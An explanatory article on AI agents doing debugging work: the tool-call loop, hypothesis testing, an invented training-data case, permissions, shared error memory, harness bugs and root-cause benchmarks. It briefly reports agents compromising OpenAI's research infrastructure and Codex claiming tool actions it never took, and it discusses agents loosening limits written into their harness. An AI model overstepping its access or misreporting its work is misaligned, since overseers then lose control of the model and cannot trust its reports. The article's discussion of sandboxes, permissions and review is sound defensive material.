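# Language-model agents as debugging investigators: running experiments, changing code and consulting other teams

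## What a debugging investigation involves

Debugging means finding out why a computer system isn't working properly and fixing it. The problem may be a crash, a slow web page, or a machine-learning model that scores worse than last week's version. Andreas Zeller, a software researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, estimated in a conversation with Clare Sudbery, *The Debugging Book* (2025), that debugging takes up half of software development. Companies now give a growing share of this work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

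An investigation starts with a symptom, the misbehaviour that somebody noticed. It ends with a lasting fix and a root cause, the defect or change that explains the symptom and whose removal makes the symptom go away. This takes more than writing text, which is all a language model does by itself.

### From text to action

A language model turns text into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the input, called the prompt, into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. Given an error message and a file of code, a model can write a likely explanation and a corrected file. The model alone cannot open another file to check the explanation or run the corrected file to see whether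 it works.

Tools make up for this. The software around the model, called the harness, lists the operations the model may request and the form each request must take. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that "the model never runs anything on its own"; other software carries out each request and returns the result.

Suppose a user asks why a program that sorts numbers fails its test. The harness sends the model the question and the list of tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to use a tool. This one names the tool for running commands and gives the command that starts the test. The harness runs the command, and the test's output says that the sorting function received three numbers instead of two. The harness adds this output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The model might then make another tool call to open the file that calls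 the sorting function.

The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. That message may be an answer, a report of finished work or, as Bolin points out, a question. A language model running in such a loop is an agent. The model stays the same between passes, but the text it receives grows, and more and more of that text records what happened when something ran.

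### The stages of the work

Guides for human engineers and newer ones for agents agree broadly on the order of work:

1. State the symptom: what should have happened, what happened instead, and under which conditions.
2. Reproduce it, so that the failure appears on demand or at a known rate.
3. Collect evidence from the code, the logs and the history of recent changes.
4. Form hypotheses about the cause.
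5. Test them with experiments that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false.
6. Change the code.
7. Verify that the symptom has gone and that nothing else has broken.
8. Report the cause, the evidence and whatever remains open.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for the engineers who keep the company's services running, says that in a major outage the engineer should get the system working as well as it can before looking for the cause, for instance by diverting traffic, and should save the logs for later. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026), a proposed process for engineering with agents, says, however, that the agent "should not patch immediately." It should first list its hypotheses and the evidence it lacks and, where possible, write a regression test (one that fails while the fault is present and passes once it is gone).

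Few investigations follow the list in order. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and found that their work is recursive. A researcher who is testing a new idea runs into a bug and starts a smaller round of hypotheses and experiments within the larger one. One of the eight estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails to work.

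### Debugging as scientific method

Most of the difficulty is in stages four and five, and the standard account of them comes from Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*. A failure means that the programmer's understanding of the program is wrong somewhere, so in the chapter *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller advises the programmer to study the program as a scientist studies a natural phenomenon. Each round has five parts: a hypothesis consistent with the observations so far, a prediction that follows from it, an experiment, an observation, and a conclusion that confirms or rejects the hypothesis.

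Zeller's example is a program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. He first checks whether the zero is in the program's memory or arises only in printing, and finds it in memory. He then supposes that the sorting function corrupts the list, which predicts that the list is still correct when it reaches the function. He rejects this hypothesis because the function receives three numbers, with a stray zero at the end, and a size of 3. Next he supposes that the wrong size causes the failure. He pauses the program when it reaches the function, sets the size to 2 by hand and lets it continue, and it prints 11 and 14. Finally, he traces the wrong size to the line that calls the function and passes a count that is one too high.

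Zeller uses "diagnosis" only for a hypothesis that explains every earlier observation, including the failure, and predicts later ones, such as the failure disappearing after the fix. He proves the cause by showing that the program fails with the original count but not when the count is reduced by one. He adds that these two runs don't show whether the program has other defects.

In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) had a language model follow this scheme. The model wrote a hypothesis, a prediction and a command for the experiment. An ordinary debugger ran the command, and the model read the result and drew a conclusion. They repeated these steps up to a limit. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which every developer surveyed already followed roughly this pattern of guess and check, with or without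 training.

A plausible explanation based only on the symptom is not a finding, because it may be wrong. In Zeller's example, the rejected hypothesis, "The sorting function spoils the list", fits the output perfectly but is false. It can be common for more than one fault to fit the same symptom. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, built 60 simulated gene networks with one hidden fault in each and let agents experiment on them. In 46 of the 60, at least one other fault would have produced the same initial readings. In 39 of those 46, the agent could have told the candidate faults apart with the experiments available to it.

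Seven models each worked through all 60 networks, for 420 sessions in total. In 108 sessions the agent never experimented on the faulty component, and none of those ended in a correct diagnosis. Agents were right in 4% of the sessions where they pushed the faulty component only up or only down, and in 71% of those where they pushed it both ways. According to the paper, pushing both ways may not have caused the success, because an agent that already suspects the right component may test it more thoroughly. The models date from early 2026 or before, and gene networks are not software, so these rates may not hold for newer models or for software debugging. But the 46 ambiguous networks would also be ambiguous to a better reasoner who saw only the first readings, because the ambiguity lies in the systems.

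An agent can repair a neural network without diagnosing the fault correctly, because a change later in the network can compensate for the fault without removing it. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Newer agents still mistake symptoms for causes. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in the weights of neural networks and asked 19 models, several released that autumn, to repair the damage. The models often guessed that the network's output had drifted and needed refitting. This guess made up between 6% and 26% of a model's hypotheses and was right between 1% and 11% of the time, because a bad output is usually an effect of the bug.

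### An invented example

The following case is an invented one, numbers included.

An engineer looks after the weekly training run at a company that builds language models. Every new model takes the same arithmetic test. On Monday the score is 64%, down from 71% last week. There is no error message. Her colleagues merged 64 changes into the training code between the two runs.

She writes down what she expected and what she got, then wonders whether the drop is just chance. Training involves chance, and scores from runs of identical code have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A drop of 7 is 1.65 times that, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, luck alone produces a drop at least that large about one time in twenty. She looks at so many scores in a year that she should expect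 to see some drops like this by chance. So she trains last week's code four times and this week's code four times, all on this week's documents, which occupies the company's computers for a day. The old code averages 70% and the new code 64%. The difference between two averages of four has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a gap of 6 is unlikely to be luck, and she concludes that the drop is real and comes with the new code.

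While the runs are going, she reads the model's wrong answers and finds that they cluster in problems with numbers above a thousand. Then she reads the list of changes and notices that a colleague has altered the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a correction training makes at each step. She drafts a persuasive paragraph arguing that the new schedule is the cause, because large numbers are rare in the training text, models learn rare things late, and the new schedule shrinks the late corrections. On Tuesday she restores the old schedule, leaves the other 63 changes alone and trains four more times. The average is 64%, so she discards the explanation.

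She could now narrow the 64 changes down to one by halving the list six times, but each round would take several training runs, so she looks for a quicker test. She wonders whether the model saw fewer large numbers than before. One of the changes touched the data loader, the code that reads documents from storage and feeds them into training. On Wednesday she runs the old and new loaders over the same 100,000 documents, which takes ten minutes and requires no training. The old loader delivers all 100,000 documents and the new one delivers 96,000. Each of the missing 4,000 contains a number written like 12_500, with an underscore before the last three digits. A colleague had added a check for corrupted text that skips any document with a mark like that inside a number, without logging it.

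She knows that the loader drops documents, but she does not yet know whether the dropped documents lowered the score. She trains a model with this week's code and the old loader and gets an average of 70%, then trains one with last week's code and the new loader and gets 64%. The drop goes away when she removes the loader change and comes back when she adds it.

By Thursday she knows the cause but does not yet know the right fix. The data team introduced the underscore format that same week. If they meant to, the loader should accept it. If a faulty export script added the underscores, skipping those documents was correct and the data team should rewrite them. She can't tell which from the code, so she sends the data team her ten-minute comparison and asks. They reply on Friday that the format is deliberate and more of it is coming. She changes the check to accept it, makes the loader count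 and log every document it skips, and adds a regression test with three short documents in the new format. Four more training runs average 70%. In her report, she names the change, gives the scores with and without it, rules out the learning-rate schedule as the cause of this drop, and lists two other models that the company trained that week on incomplete data.

Google observes that in complex systems, several factors can jointly cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. Here, the new loader and the new document format caused the failure together. The new loader would not have harmed last week's documents, and the old loader handled the new format without trouble.

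Real training runs fail silently in much the same way. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company's account of how it trained a language model, describes debugging a data loader at two in the morning and a subtle bug in the code that splits the model across processors. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team found the bug after one trillion tokens of training, when the model was performing worse than expected. Processors that each needed their own random seed (the starting value for random numbers) had all used the same one, and the team had to restart the run. One of the researchers whom Owen interviewed said that bugs of this type, which raise no errors, are much harder to debug than others, and that automating this debugging would be far more useful.

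### What the work needs beyond text

On Monday morning, a language model could have written the paragraph about the learning-rate schedule. Showing that the paragraph was wrong and finding the correct explanation required six things that text alone does not provide.

The engineer needed access both to act and to observe. She launched training runs, swapped one loader for another and edited the code. An agent that could edit the loader but not view the stored documents would never have seen the underscores. Because the loader logged nothing, she had to produce the decisive observation herself by running both versions side by side.

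Time and computing power limit an investigation. The case took 24 training runs after the original two, which used the company's machines for about three days. An agent's results also depend on how much time it has. Faro and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon 25 minutes and then two hours on nine of the problems in *Bench the Weights*. On average, it recovered 25% of the lost performance in the shorter time and 83% in the longer.

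She had to remember which combination of code, loader and documents had produced which score. Zeller compares debugging without notes to playing the code-breaking game Mastermind in one's head, and recommends keeping a logbook of every hypothesis and result. An agent has a related problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A long series of tool calls can exceed that limit, and Bolin describes how Codex then replaces the record with a shorter one. If the shorter record omits a rejected hypothesis, the agent may test it again.

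An investigator may have the access to do something without having permission to do it. The engineer could have used her account to occupy the company's machines for a month or overwrite the data team's documents, but her job allowed neither. Codex's prompt describes the limits on its commands and when to ask the user before running one.

Lastly, she needed people who could answer her questions. Six of Owen's eight researchers stressed that communication was part of their work, mostly through informal talk within a project. In a case from Google's chapter, engineers could not explain why a customer's application was slow, so they passed the problem to the developers of the underlying platform. One of those developers noticed a correlation with the rise in delays. An agent can end its loop with a question, but the question goes to whoever set the task. In the invented case, that person would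 still have had to ask the data team.

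## Tools, access and memory the agent needs

The engineer in the invented case read code, compared versions, launched training runs and wrote to the data team. An agent can do these things only if someone has connected the right tools, granted the right access and given it somewhere to keep its results. These can matter as much as skill at writing code. In *PegasusAI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which agents build and repair scientific computations on shared computers. In earlier work on twelve such computations, they found that much of the effort went into debugging the systems around the computation, such as schedulers, software environments, data transfers and remote machines, and that the logic was usually not the main source of effort.

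### How a tool is defined

A tool definition has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which lists the inputs and their types. The invented definition below follows the format in Anthropic's *Define tools*. The tool lets an agent search logs, the messages a running program records about its activity.

```json
{
  "name": "search_logs",
  "description": "Returns up to 50 log lines from one service between two times, oldest first. Use it to see what a service recorded around a failure. A service logs only what its code tells it to log, so an empty result does not prove that nothing happened.",
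  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "service": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string"},
      "end": {"type": "string"},
      "contains": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["service", "start", "end"]
  }
}
```

To look for skipped documents in Monday's training run, the model would produce a call like this:

```json
{"name": "search_logs",
 "input": {"service": "data-loader", "start": "2026-11-30T06:00Z",
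           "end": "2026-11-30T07:00Z", "contains": "skipped"}}
```

A real call also includes an identifier, which the harness returns with the result. In the invented case, the search would find nothing because the loader logged nothing. Without the last sentence of the description, an agent might take the empty result as proof that the loader had skipped no documents, and drop the correct hypothesis. Anthropic considers detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work. It recommends writing at least three or four sentences and stating what information the tool does not return.

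Missing inputs are another source of error. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, when a request leaves out a required input, Opus models are much more likely to notice and ask for it, while Sonnet models may guess. For example, a model asked about the weather without a location might fill in New York. In an investigation, a guessed service name or date can return real log lines from the wrong system or date, and that mistake is harder to spot than an error message.

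### What each tool makes possible

The most general tool is the shell, a program that runs typed commands. An agent can use it to search files, install packages, start programs and see what is running. A file editor lets the agent change a few lines without rewriting the whole file. Anthropic publishes definitions for both tools and trains Claude on them. Its shell tool keeps one session open, so a setting made by one command still applies to the next. An agent that can't run commands has to guess what the code does from reading it. If it can't write files, it may find the right line but can't add a logging statement there or try a fix.

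A version-control system such as Git stores the past states of the code, with the author and date of each change. The engineer needed this history to list the 64 changes and to restore the old schedule and the old loader. An agent that receives only the current files can't compare the last good version with the first bad one, so it has to treat every line as a possible cause. Git also keeps experiments separate. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents that LinkedIn uses to write, train and improve machine-learning models. When these agents test several ideas at once, each idea gets its own working copy of the code, and all the copies start from the same version.

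A test runner executes a project's tests and reports which ones pass. An agent needs one to show that a failure occurs and that a fix has removed it. A full training run is an expensive test, so LinkedIn's agents first train a new model for 30 steps on a single GPU, the type of processor that does most machine-learning work. This short run shows whether the model's error falls and its numbers stay valid before the company commits more GPUs.

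Telemetry is the data that a running system records about itself, chiefly logs, measurements and traces of requests. Some faults are hard to see without it. In PegasusAI Studio, a step that usually takes seconds once occupied a machine for forty minutes while the status page showed no failure. Thareja and colleagues added a check that flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times its normal duration. A database holds the list of jobs and what each produced, but only the scheduler records why a job is waiting or on hold, so a monitoring program merges the two sources into one stream of events, which the agent reads instead of screen output.

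An agent needs access to a job scheduler, which queues work for shared computers and starts it when there is room. Without one, the agent can run only what fits on its own machine, which would have ruled out the 24 training runs in the invented case. The agent's files must also be kept while it waits for jobs to finish. LinkedIn gives each agent a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that lasts up to seven days. It allocates GPUs separately, so it can take them back for more urgent work without ending the investigation.

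Schedulers also cause failures. HTCondor, the scheduler in PegasusAI Studio, starts each job in a clean environment, so an access key that the user has set in the shell never reaches the job. The job then fails with an error message that doesn't show the cause. The agent can look up this failure in a table of known errors, causes and fixes.

Documentation search supplies what the model did not learn in training, such as recent changes to a library or the rules of a company's internal systems. Without it, an agent may keep calling a function in a form that the installed version no longer accepts. The documentation must also be current. Thareja and colleagues maintained two copies of their instructions for agents, which diverged until one covered Docker and the other Apptainer, a different program for packaging software.

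A messaging tool lets the agent ask people about things that no file contains, such as whether the data team meant to change its number format. Without one, the agent can ask only the person who set the task. At LinkedIn, when a task needs a person, the system alerts the responsible team by chat and pauses the task without holding any GPUs.

### Permissions at each step

The right level of permission depends on the step. The table applies four levels to the invented case.

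| Permission | What it is enough for | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Collecting evidence | Reading the list of changes, the model's wrong answers and the stored documents |
| Write in a sandbox | Experiments and trial fixes | Running both loaders on the same documents; training with the old loader |
| Propose a change for review | A lasting fix to shared code | Changing the loader's check and adding the regression test |
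| Change a live system | Emergency repairs and changes that take effect at once | Rewriting the data team's documents, had the underscores been a mistake |

Finding the cause required only the first two levels of access. Whoever sets the task can start the agent with those and grant more when there is a fix to deliver.

Coding agents have settings that correspond to some of these levels. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles for Codex. The first allows only reading, the second also allows writing in the project's folders and temporary directories, and the third removes the local restrictions. A separate setting determines when Codex asks for approval. In the preset that OpenAI describes as lower-risk, Codex works freely inside the project's folders and asks before it goes beyond them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode that lets it read files and run read-only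 commands but not edit the source code. Its least restrictive mode skips permission prompts.

Permission prompts are a weak safeguard because, unlike a sandbox, they depend on people's attention, and many people stop reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, about a fifth approved requests by default, and a third had become less careful over time. The paper also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

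At LinkedIn, agents propose lasting changes and engineers decide whether to accept them. An experiment may fail because the new model is bad, or because of a fault in the training environment, in other software that the code depends on, or in the harness. If the model isn't the cause, the agent reads the error logs, diagnoses the problem and writes a fix. It submits changes to the harness as pull requests, which are proposed changes that go through the company's normal code review and integration tests before they enter the shared code. Integration tests check that the parts of a system work together. Review is especially important here because the harness contains the agent's limits, and an agent that could edit it freely could loosen them.

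New model code also goes to an engineer as a pull request before full-scale training, and an engineer must approve deployment. Ray and colleagues report that 92 of 115 runs completed code generation and full-scale training, and that 77 of those 92 produced models that met the quality requirements. These rates describe whole workflows, so they don't show how good the harness repairs were. Generating and repairing code on sample data took a median of 6.3 hours, and training, evaluation and export took a median of 2.8 hours. The median time from start to exported model, including review, was 2.4 days, so much of that time was probably spent waiting for reviewers or machines.

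*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes between the code an agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it, and points out that a developer has to check both. Many debugging actions, such as querying a database or restarting a service, leave no trace in the code in the pull request, so a reviewer needs the log of tool calls to check them.

An agent can also do harm by reading data. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98.1% were more comfortable with read-only access, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. LinkedIn lets training jobs read production data through a read-only path and keeps its members' data out of the text its agents receive. Withholding data from an agent makes some bugs harder to find. In the invented case, an agent that couldn't see the skipped documents would have to write a program to report what they had in common,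 without knowing what to look for.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training on July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions. Anyone who equips an agent should therefore plan for the possibility that its sandbox fails. If it does, the damage depends largely on which credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) the agent can reach. An agent's credentials should cover only the systems its task requires and should expire when the task ends. The agent should not be able to read credentials for live systems or for the systems that monitor or grade it.

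PegasusAI Studio implements part of this advice. It creates a new scheduler credential for the user at the start of each session, and the agent works under that user's identity. There is no shared account, so operators can trace every job to a person, and the agent has no privileges the user lacks. The user's privileges may still be wider than the task requires, as the engineer's were.

Credentials can also determine which tools an agent sees. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, a server can list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. If the agent also has a shell and a powerful credential, it may still be able to contact the service behind a hidden tool directly.

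### Limited context and repeated bugs

Every tool result uses up some of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked for one database record and the agent retrieved ten thousand. The next request to the model exceeded the limit, and the agent crashed. Anthropic advises designing tools to return only the fields the model needs for its next step, because long results also make it harder for the model to pick out what matters.

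When Codex shortens the record of a long session, it can lose details. In one case Chen and colleagues examined, the shorter record left out edits the agent had already made to several files. The agent wrote a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user.

An agent can also lose a finding in other ways. A new session starts without the text of the last one unless the harness supplies it, and agents that work in parallel don't automatically see each other's results. A model given the same task and no record of an error tends to write similar code and run into the same error again.

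In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this and tested a remedy in AIDE, an agent that writes programs to make predictions from tables of data. AIDE keeps a tree of program versions, and at each step it writes a new program, debugs one that crashed or improves one that works. When a program crashes, AIDE uses the error message only to repair that program, so other branches of the tree can hit the same error and have to solve it again. In one run, AIDE used an option that the installed version of a library no longer accepted. It then wrote nearly identical code 72 more times, and only 2 of the run's 74 programs worked.

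The remedy, which they call a debug consultant, is a list of errors that all branches share:

1. When a program crashes, the harness reduces the error report to the type of error, a short signature and the approach that caused it.
2. When another program gets past the error, the harness records what worked.
3. Before AIDE writes or improves a program, the harness adds the banned patterns and proven fixes to the prompt. For a repair, it adds only the entries that concern the current error.

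For example, one entry bans an outdated way of requesting progress messages and gives the current one. A fixed rule also ends any branch that runs out of time or produces an empty log.

Au and colleagues ran AIDE with and without the consultant on nine prediction tasks, ten times each. Every run used GPT-5-mini and had two hours on 22 processor cores. A run earned a gold medal if its score would have placed it in the top 10% of the human competitors.

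| AIDE, 90 runs in each condition | Without consultant | With consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that hit a bug already seen in the same run | 46% | 7.8% |
| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Series of crashes that ended at the first repair | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 (81%) | 90 (100%) |
| Gold medals | 22 | 38 |

Both conditions used the same language model, so the improvement came from the harness. A second agent, ML-Master, made a valid submission in every run even without the consultant, but adding the consultant still raised its gold medals from 18 to 29.

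It's less clear how much of the gain came from sharing errors between branches. With the consultant, the first program worked in the median run, and a list that starts empty can't help the first program. Au and colleagues write that the consultant supplies the constraints of the environment before the agent writes any code, so part of the gain probably came from information available at the start. The effect may be smaller with the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger than GPT-5-mini and may make fewer of these errors.

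A debugging agent would need a somewhat different list. Ending every branch that times out makes sense in a two-hour competition, but in debugging a timeout may be the symptom under investigation. A shared list can also spread a mistake, because once an agent blames the wrong option, every branch avoids it. Each entry should therefore include the evidence for it. In another experiment by Au and colleagues, ML-Master's memory recorded that an approach had crashed but not why, and the agent kept trying variants of it.

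LinkedIn stores the history of experiments outside the agent's context. A separate program records every result, tracks the best version so far and counts the time used. This record carries over from one agent session to the next. Like the debug consultant's list, LinkedIn's memory of successful repairs lets later runs use a known fix instead of diagnosing the problem again.

### When the harness is at fault

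Even with good tools and a good memory, an investigation can fail because of the harness. Chen and colleagues examined 3,037 reports from two open-source agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two open-source frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of the reports, the bug appeared only when the model gave a particular response and the harness handled it badly. All the reports had received discussion or a proposed fix, so the counts don't show how often such bugs occur in ordinary use.

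The largest group, 108 of the 255, were silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but gave a fluent, wrong result without warning. Another 71 were crashes. In 34 cases the user received an error message instead of an answer, in 33 the agent repeated the same action without progress, and in 9 it stopped responding.

In one of the silent errors, Codex said it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. Such an error would be especially damaging in a debugging report. The final message alone would not have revealed it, so a reader of an agent's report should check the claimed tests against the log of tool calls.

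A bug in the agent's harness can look like a fault in the program under investigation. In one case, Codex ran a command that exceeded its time limit. The harness stopped the main process, but a second process that the command had started kept running. The harness kept waiting for output from that second process, so Codex appeared to be still working. Someone watching might well have blamed the program for being slow. Running the same command by hand, outside the harness, is a quick way to check whether the harness or the program is at fault.

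The same mistake by a model can have different effects in different harnesses. When models passed unexpected inputs to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, because it often passes the error directly to the user's program. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, and in 13 of 29 cases the agent got stuck repeating the attempt. In one loop, the agent tried to replace a line of text that did not exactly match anything in the file. It reread the file, made the same mistake again, and kept going until it reached its limit or the user closed the session.

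Developers often don't settle whether the fix belongs in the harness or the model. Of the 255 cases, they changed the harness in 62, attributed 39 to the model, discussed 116 without deciding, and did not respond to 38. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file, and suggested that the harness check the file's version before applying the model's edits. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem needed a solution in the model. People who edit code while an agent is working on it can avoid the problem by giving the agent a separate copy.

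## Collecting evidence from a running system

The engineer in the invented training case could run the old and new code on the same documents as often as her budget allowed. Someone investigating an online shop while its customers are getting error messages rarely has that option. The system keeps changing, a careless test can make things worse for customers, and most of the evidence is what the system recorded about itself before anyone noticed a problem.

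### Why live systems are hard to diagnose

A large online service usually consists of many small programs, called microservices, that send each other requests over a network. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two ways a fault in one microservice can spread to another. A payment service can fail because its database has failed, or one service can disturb another that runs on the same machine. Either way, the symptom can appear several steps from the cause, and the service that produces the most error messages may have nothing wrong with it.

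Some failures also outlast the event that triggered them. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built one in a hotel-booking system for *SREGym*. They allowed each internal request 50 milliseconds and up to 30 retries, sent the system 3,000 requests per second, and briefly cut its processor time. Requests timed out, the services retried them all at once, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage had ended. Such a failure has two causes, the retry settings and the resource shortage, and no agent identified both in SREGym's problems of this type.

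Besides logs, investigators rely on metrics and traces. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as processor use or response time. A trace follows one request from service to service and shows how long each step took. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave language models alerts from all three sources, then withheld one kind at a time. The models got worse at locating the fault without metrics and worse at identifying its type without logs. Withholding traces often improved their answers, because the trace alerts were numerous and noisy and distracted the models from other evidence. All six models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the largest had 104 billion parameters. Current models may make better use of traces.

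A running system produces far more telemetry than an agent can read. Half an hour of it from one of OpenRCA's systems came to about 2 gigabytes, many times what fits in a model's context (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). One solution is to let the agent write its own searches and small analysis programs. *EviRCA* (2026) describes this as costly and unstable, and instead uses ordinary code to pick out the unusual values before the model starts to reason. The drawback is that the model never sees what the code leaves out.

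SREGym offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. Stratus, an agent built for this work, filters the telemetry first, while the coding agent Claude Code searches it directly. With the same underlying model, Claude Code used 1.8 times as many tokens but diagnosed 72.6% of the failures correctly, against 61.5% for Stratus. The agents differ in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the gap.

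### One incident from alert to cause

The following incident is invented, numbers included.

An online shop runs on Kubernetes, software that starts, connects and restarts programs across a group of machines. At 14:06 an alert reports that 12% of checkouts are failing, up from the usual 0.3%. An agent with read-only access starts with the metrics and finds that the failures began at 14:02. The number of visitors is normal, which rules out a rush of customers, and every machine has processor time and memory to spare. Product pages load as usual, so the web server and the network as a whole are working.

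The agent then compares the traces of 100 failed checkouts with those of 100 successful ones. Three of the failures are declined cards, about the usual daily number. The other 97 all stop at the same point, where the payment service requests an exchange rate from the currency service and times out after two seconds. The successful customers all paid in the shop's home currency, so their checkouts never needed an exchange rate. This rules out every service outside that path. It also accounts for the 12%, which is roughly the share of customers who pay in a foreign currency. The payment service produces all the error messages, but it is only waiting for the currency service, and the traces don't show why that service doesn't respond.

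The payment service has logged repeated timeouts, and the currency service has logged nothing since 14:02. Either the currency service has crashed or no requests are reaching it. Kubernetes shows it running and passing its health checks, which rules out a crash.

Finally, the agent lists the changes from the hour before the failures. A new version of the payment service went live at 13:20, but foreign-currency checkouts succeeded for forty minutes after that, so the new version can't be the whole explanation. A new banner appeared on the home page at 14:01, which fits the timing, but checkouts don't use the banner. The security team also added a network policy at 14:01. A network policy is a rule that limits which services may connect to each other, and this one makes the currency service accept connections only from services labeled `team: checkout`. The agent finds that the payment service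 is labeled `team: payments`.

The agent has now seen both the rule and the label that fails to match it. The mismatch explains when the failures began, which customers they affect, and why a healthy service has an empty log. The agent still has to change the policy and see whether the failures stop. That experiment needs more than read-only access.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of 59 recorded incidents, includes a similar one. The alerts show when the incident happened, and the traces and logs narrow the problem to traffic through the shop's front end. A map of the system shows the affected services, and the configuration files contain a network policy that blocks the front end.

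### How often agents find the cause

In each ITBench-AA task, the agent gets a frozen copy of an incident's alerts, telemetry and configuration, and has up to 100 turns to search it with a shell. It then submits a list of the components it thinks caused the incident. If the list omits any true cause, it scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of listed components that were causes. An agent that finds the single cause but also lists one component that wasn't a cause gets 50%, so an average of 50% doesn't mean that the agent solved half of the incidents.

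At the launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%.

Longer investigations did not score better. At launch, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to add side effects, or the tool that had injected the fault, to their lists and lost points for it. The model that used the fewest turns in November, GPT-6 Astra with 12.9 per task, was not among the top three either. These comparisons are all between different models, so they can't show whether a given model would do better if it stopped sooner.

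*ORCA-Bench*, also from 2026, is harder in several respects. Gong, Choi and colleagues ran an online shop of 19 microservices, written in 13 programming languages, for six days and collected more than 50 gigabytes of telemetry. Agents query this data through the same monitoring tools that engineers use and can also read the source code. The 1,079 scenarios vary in how precise the first report is, how long the fault went unnoticed and how many faults overlap. In some scenarios nothing is wrong, and the agent should say so.

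Of the five leading models tested, the best named every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with reports as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best result was 10%. Agents often blamed the most visible symptom, and the weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of incidents. Taking away the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, so agents often needed the code as well as telemetry to find the fault.

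Traversal, which wrote ORCA-bench with researchers at Columbia University and Cornell Tech, sells agents for this work and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short. It argues that the models would do even worse in real companies, where systems are larger and several problems need attention at once. It also points out that the agents in the test start without knowledge of the organisation. That is a reason to expect better results in real companies, which can give their agents the past incident reports and instructions that the test withholds.

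*RCA Bench*, from the monitoring-software company Edge Delta, looks much easier. It gives full marks for naming the commit (a recorded change to the code) that caused an incident, and zero for blaming a harmless release from around the same time. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get all 108 trials right. The cause is always a commit, so the agent has a list of candidates to check, whereas in ORCA-bench it may have to find several overlapping faults from a one-line complaint. The models also differ, so the gap between 25% and 100% doesn't reflect the difference between the tasks alone. For someone choosing an agent, the more relevant result is the one from the situation closer to their own.

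Unrelated disturbances also make diagnosis harder. SREGym runs a real system and can add brief, harmless faults, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. This noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses from 72.6% to 62.6% for Claude Code and from 70.0% to 59.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4. Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that the agents all pursued the first plausible anomaly they came across. Several had found evidence of the true cause but set it aside because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

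### From predicting a cause to investigating one

Early tests did not require this kind of investigation. OpenRCA, published in 2025, contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The model is given the half-hour in which a failure occurred and a list of all possible components and reasons. It must then name some combination of the component, the time and the reason. The best result at publication was 11.34%, by Claude 3.5 in an agent that wrote programs to analyse the data.

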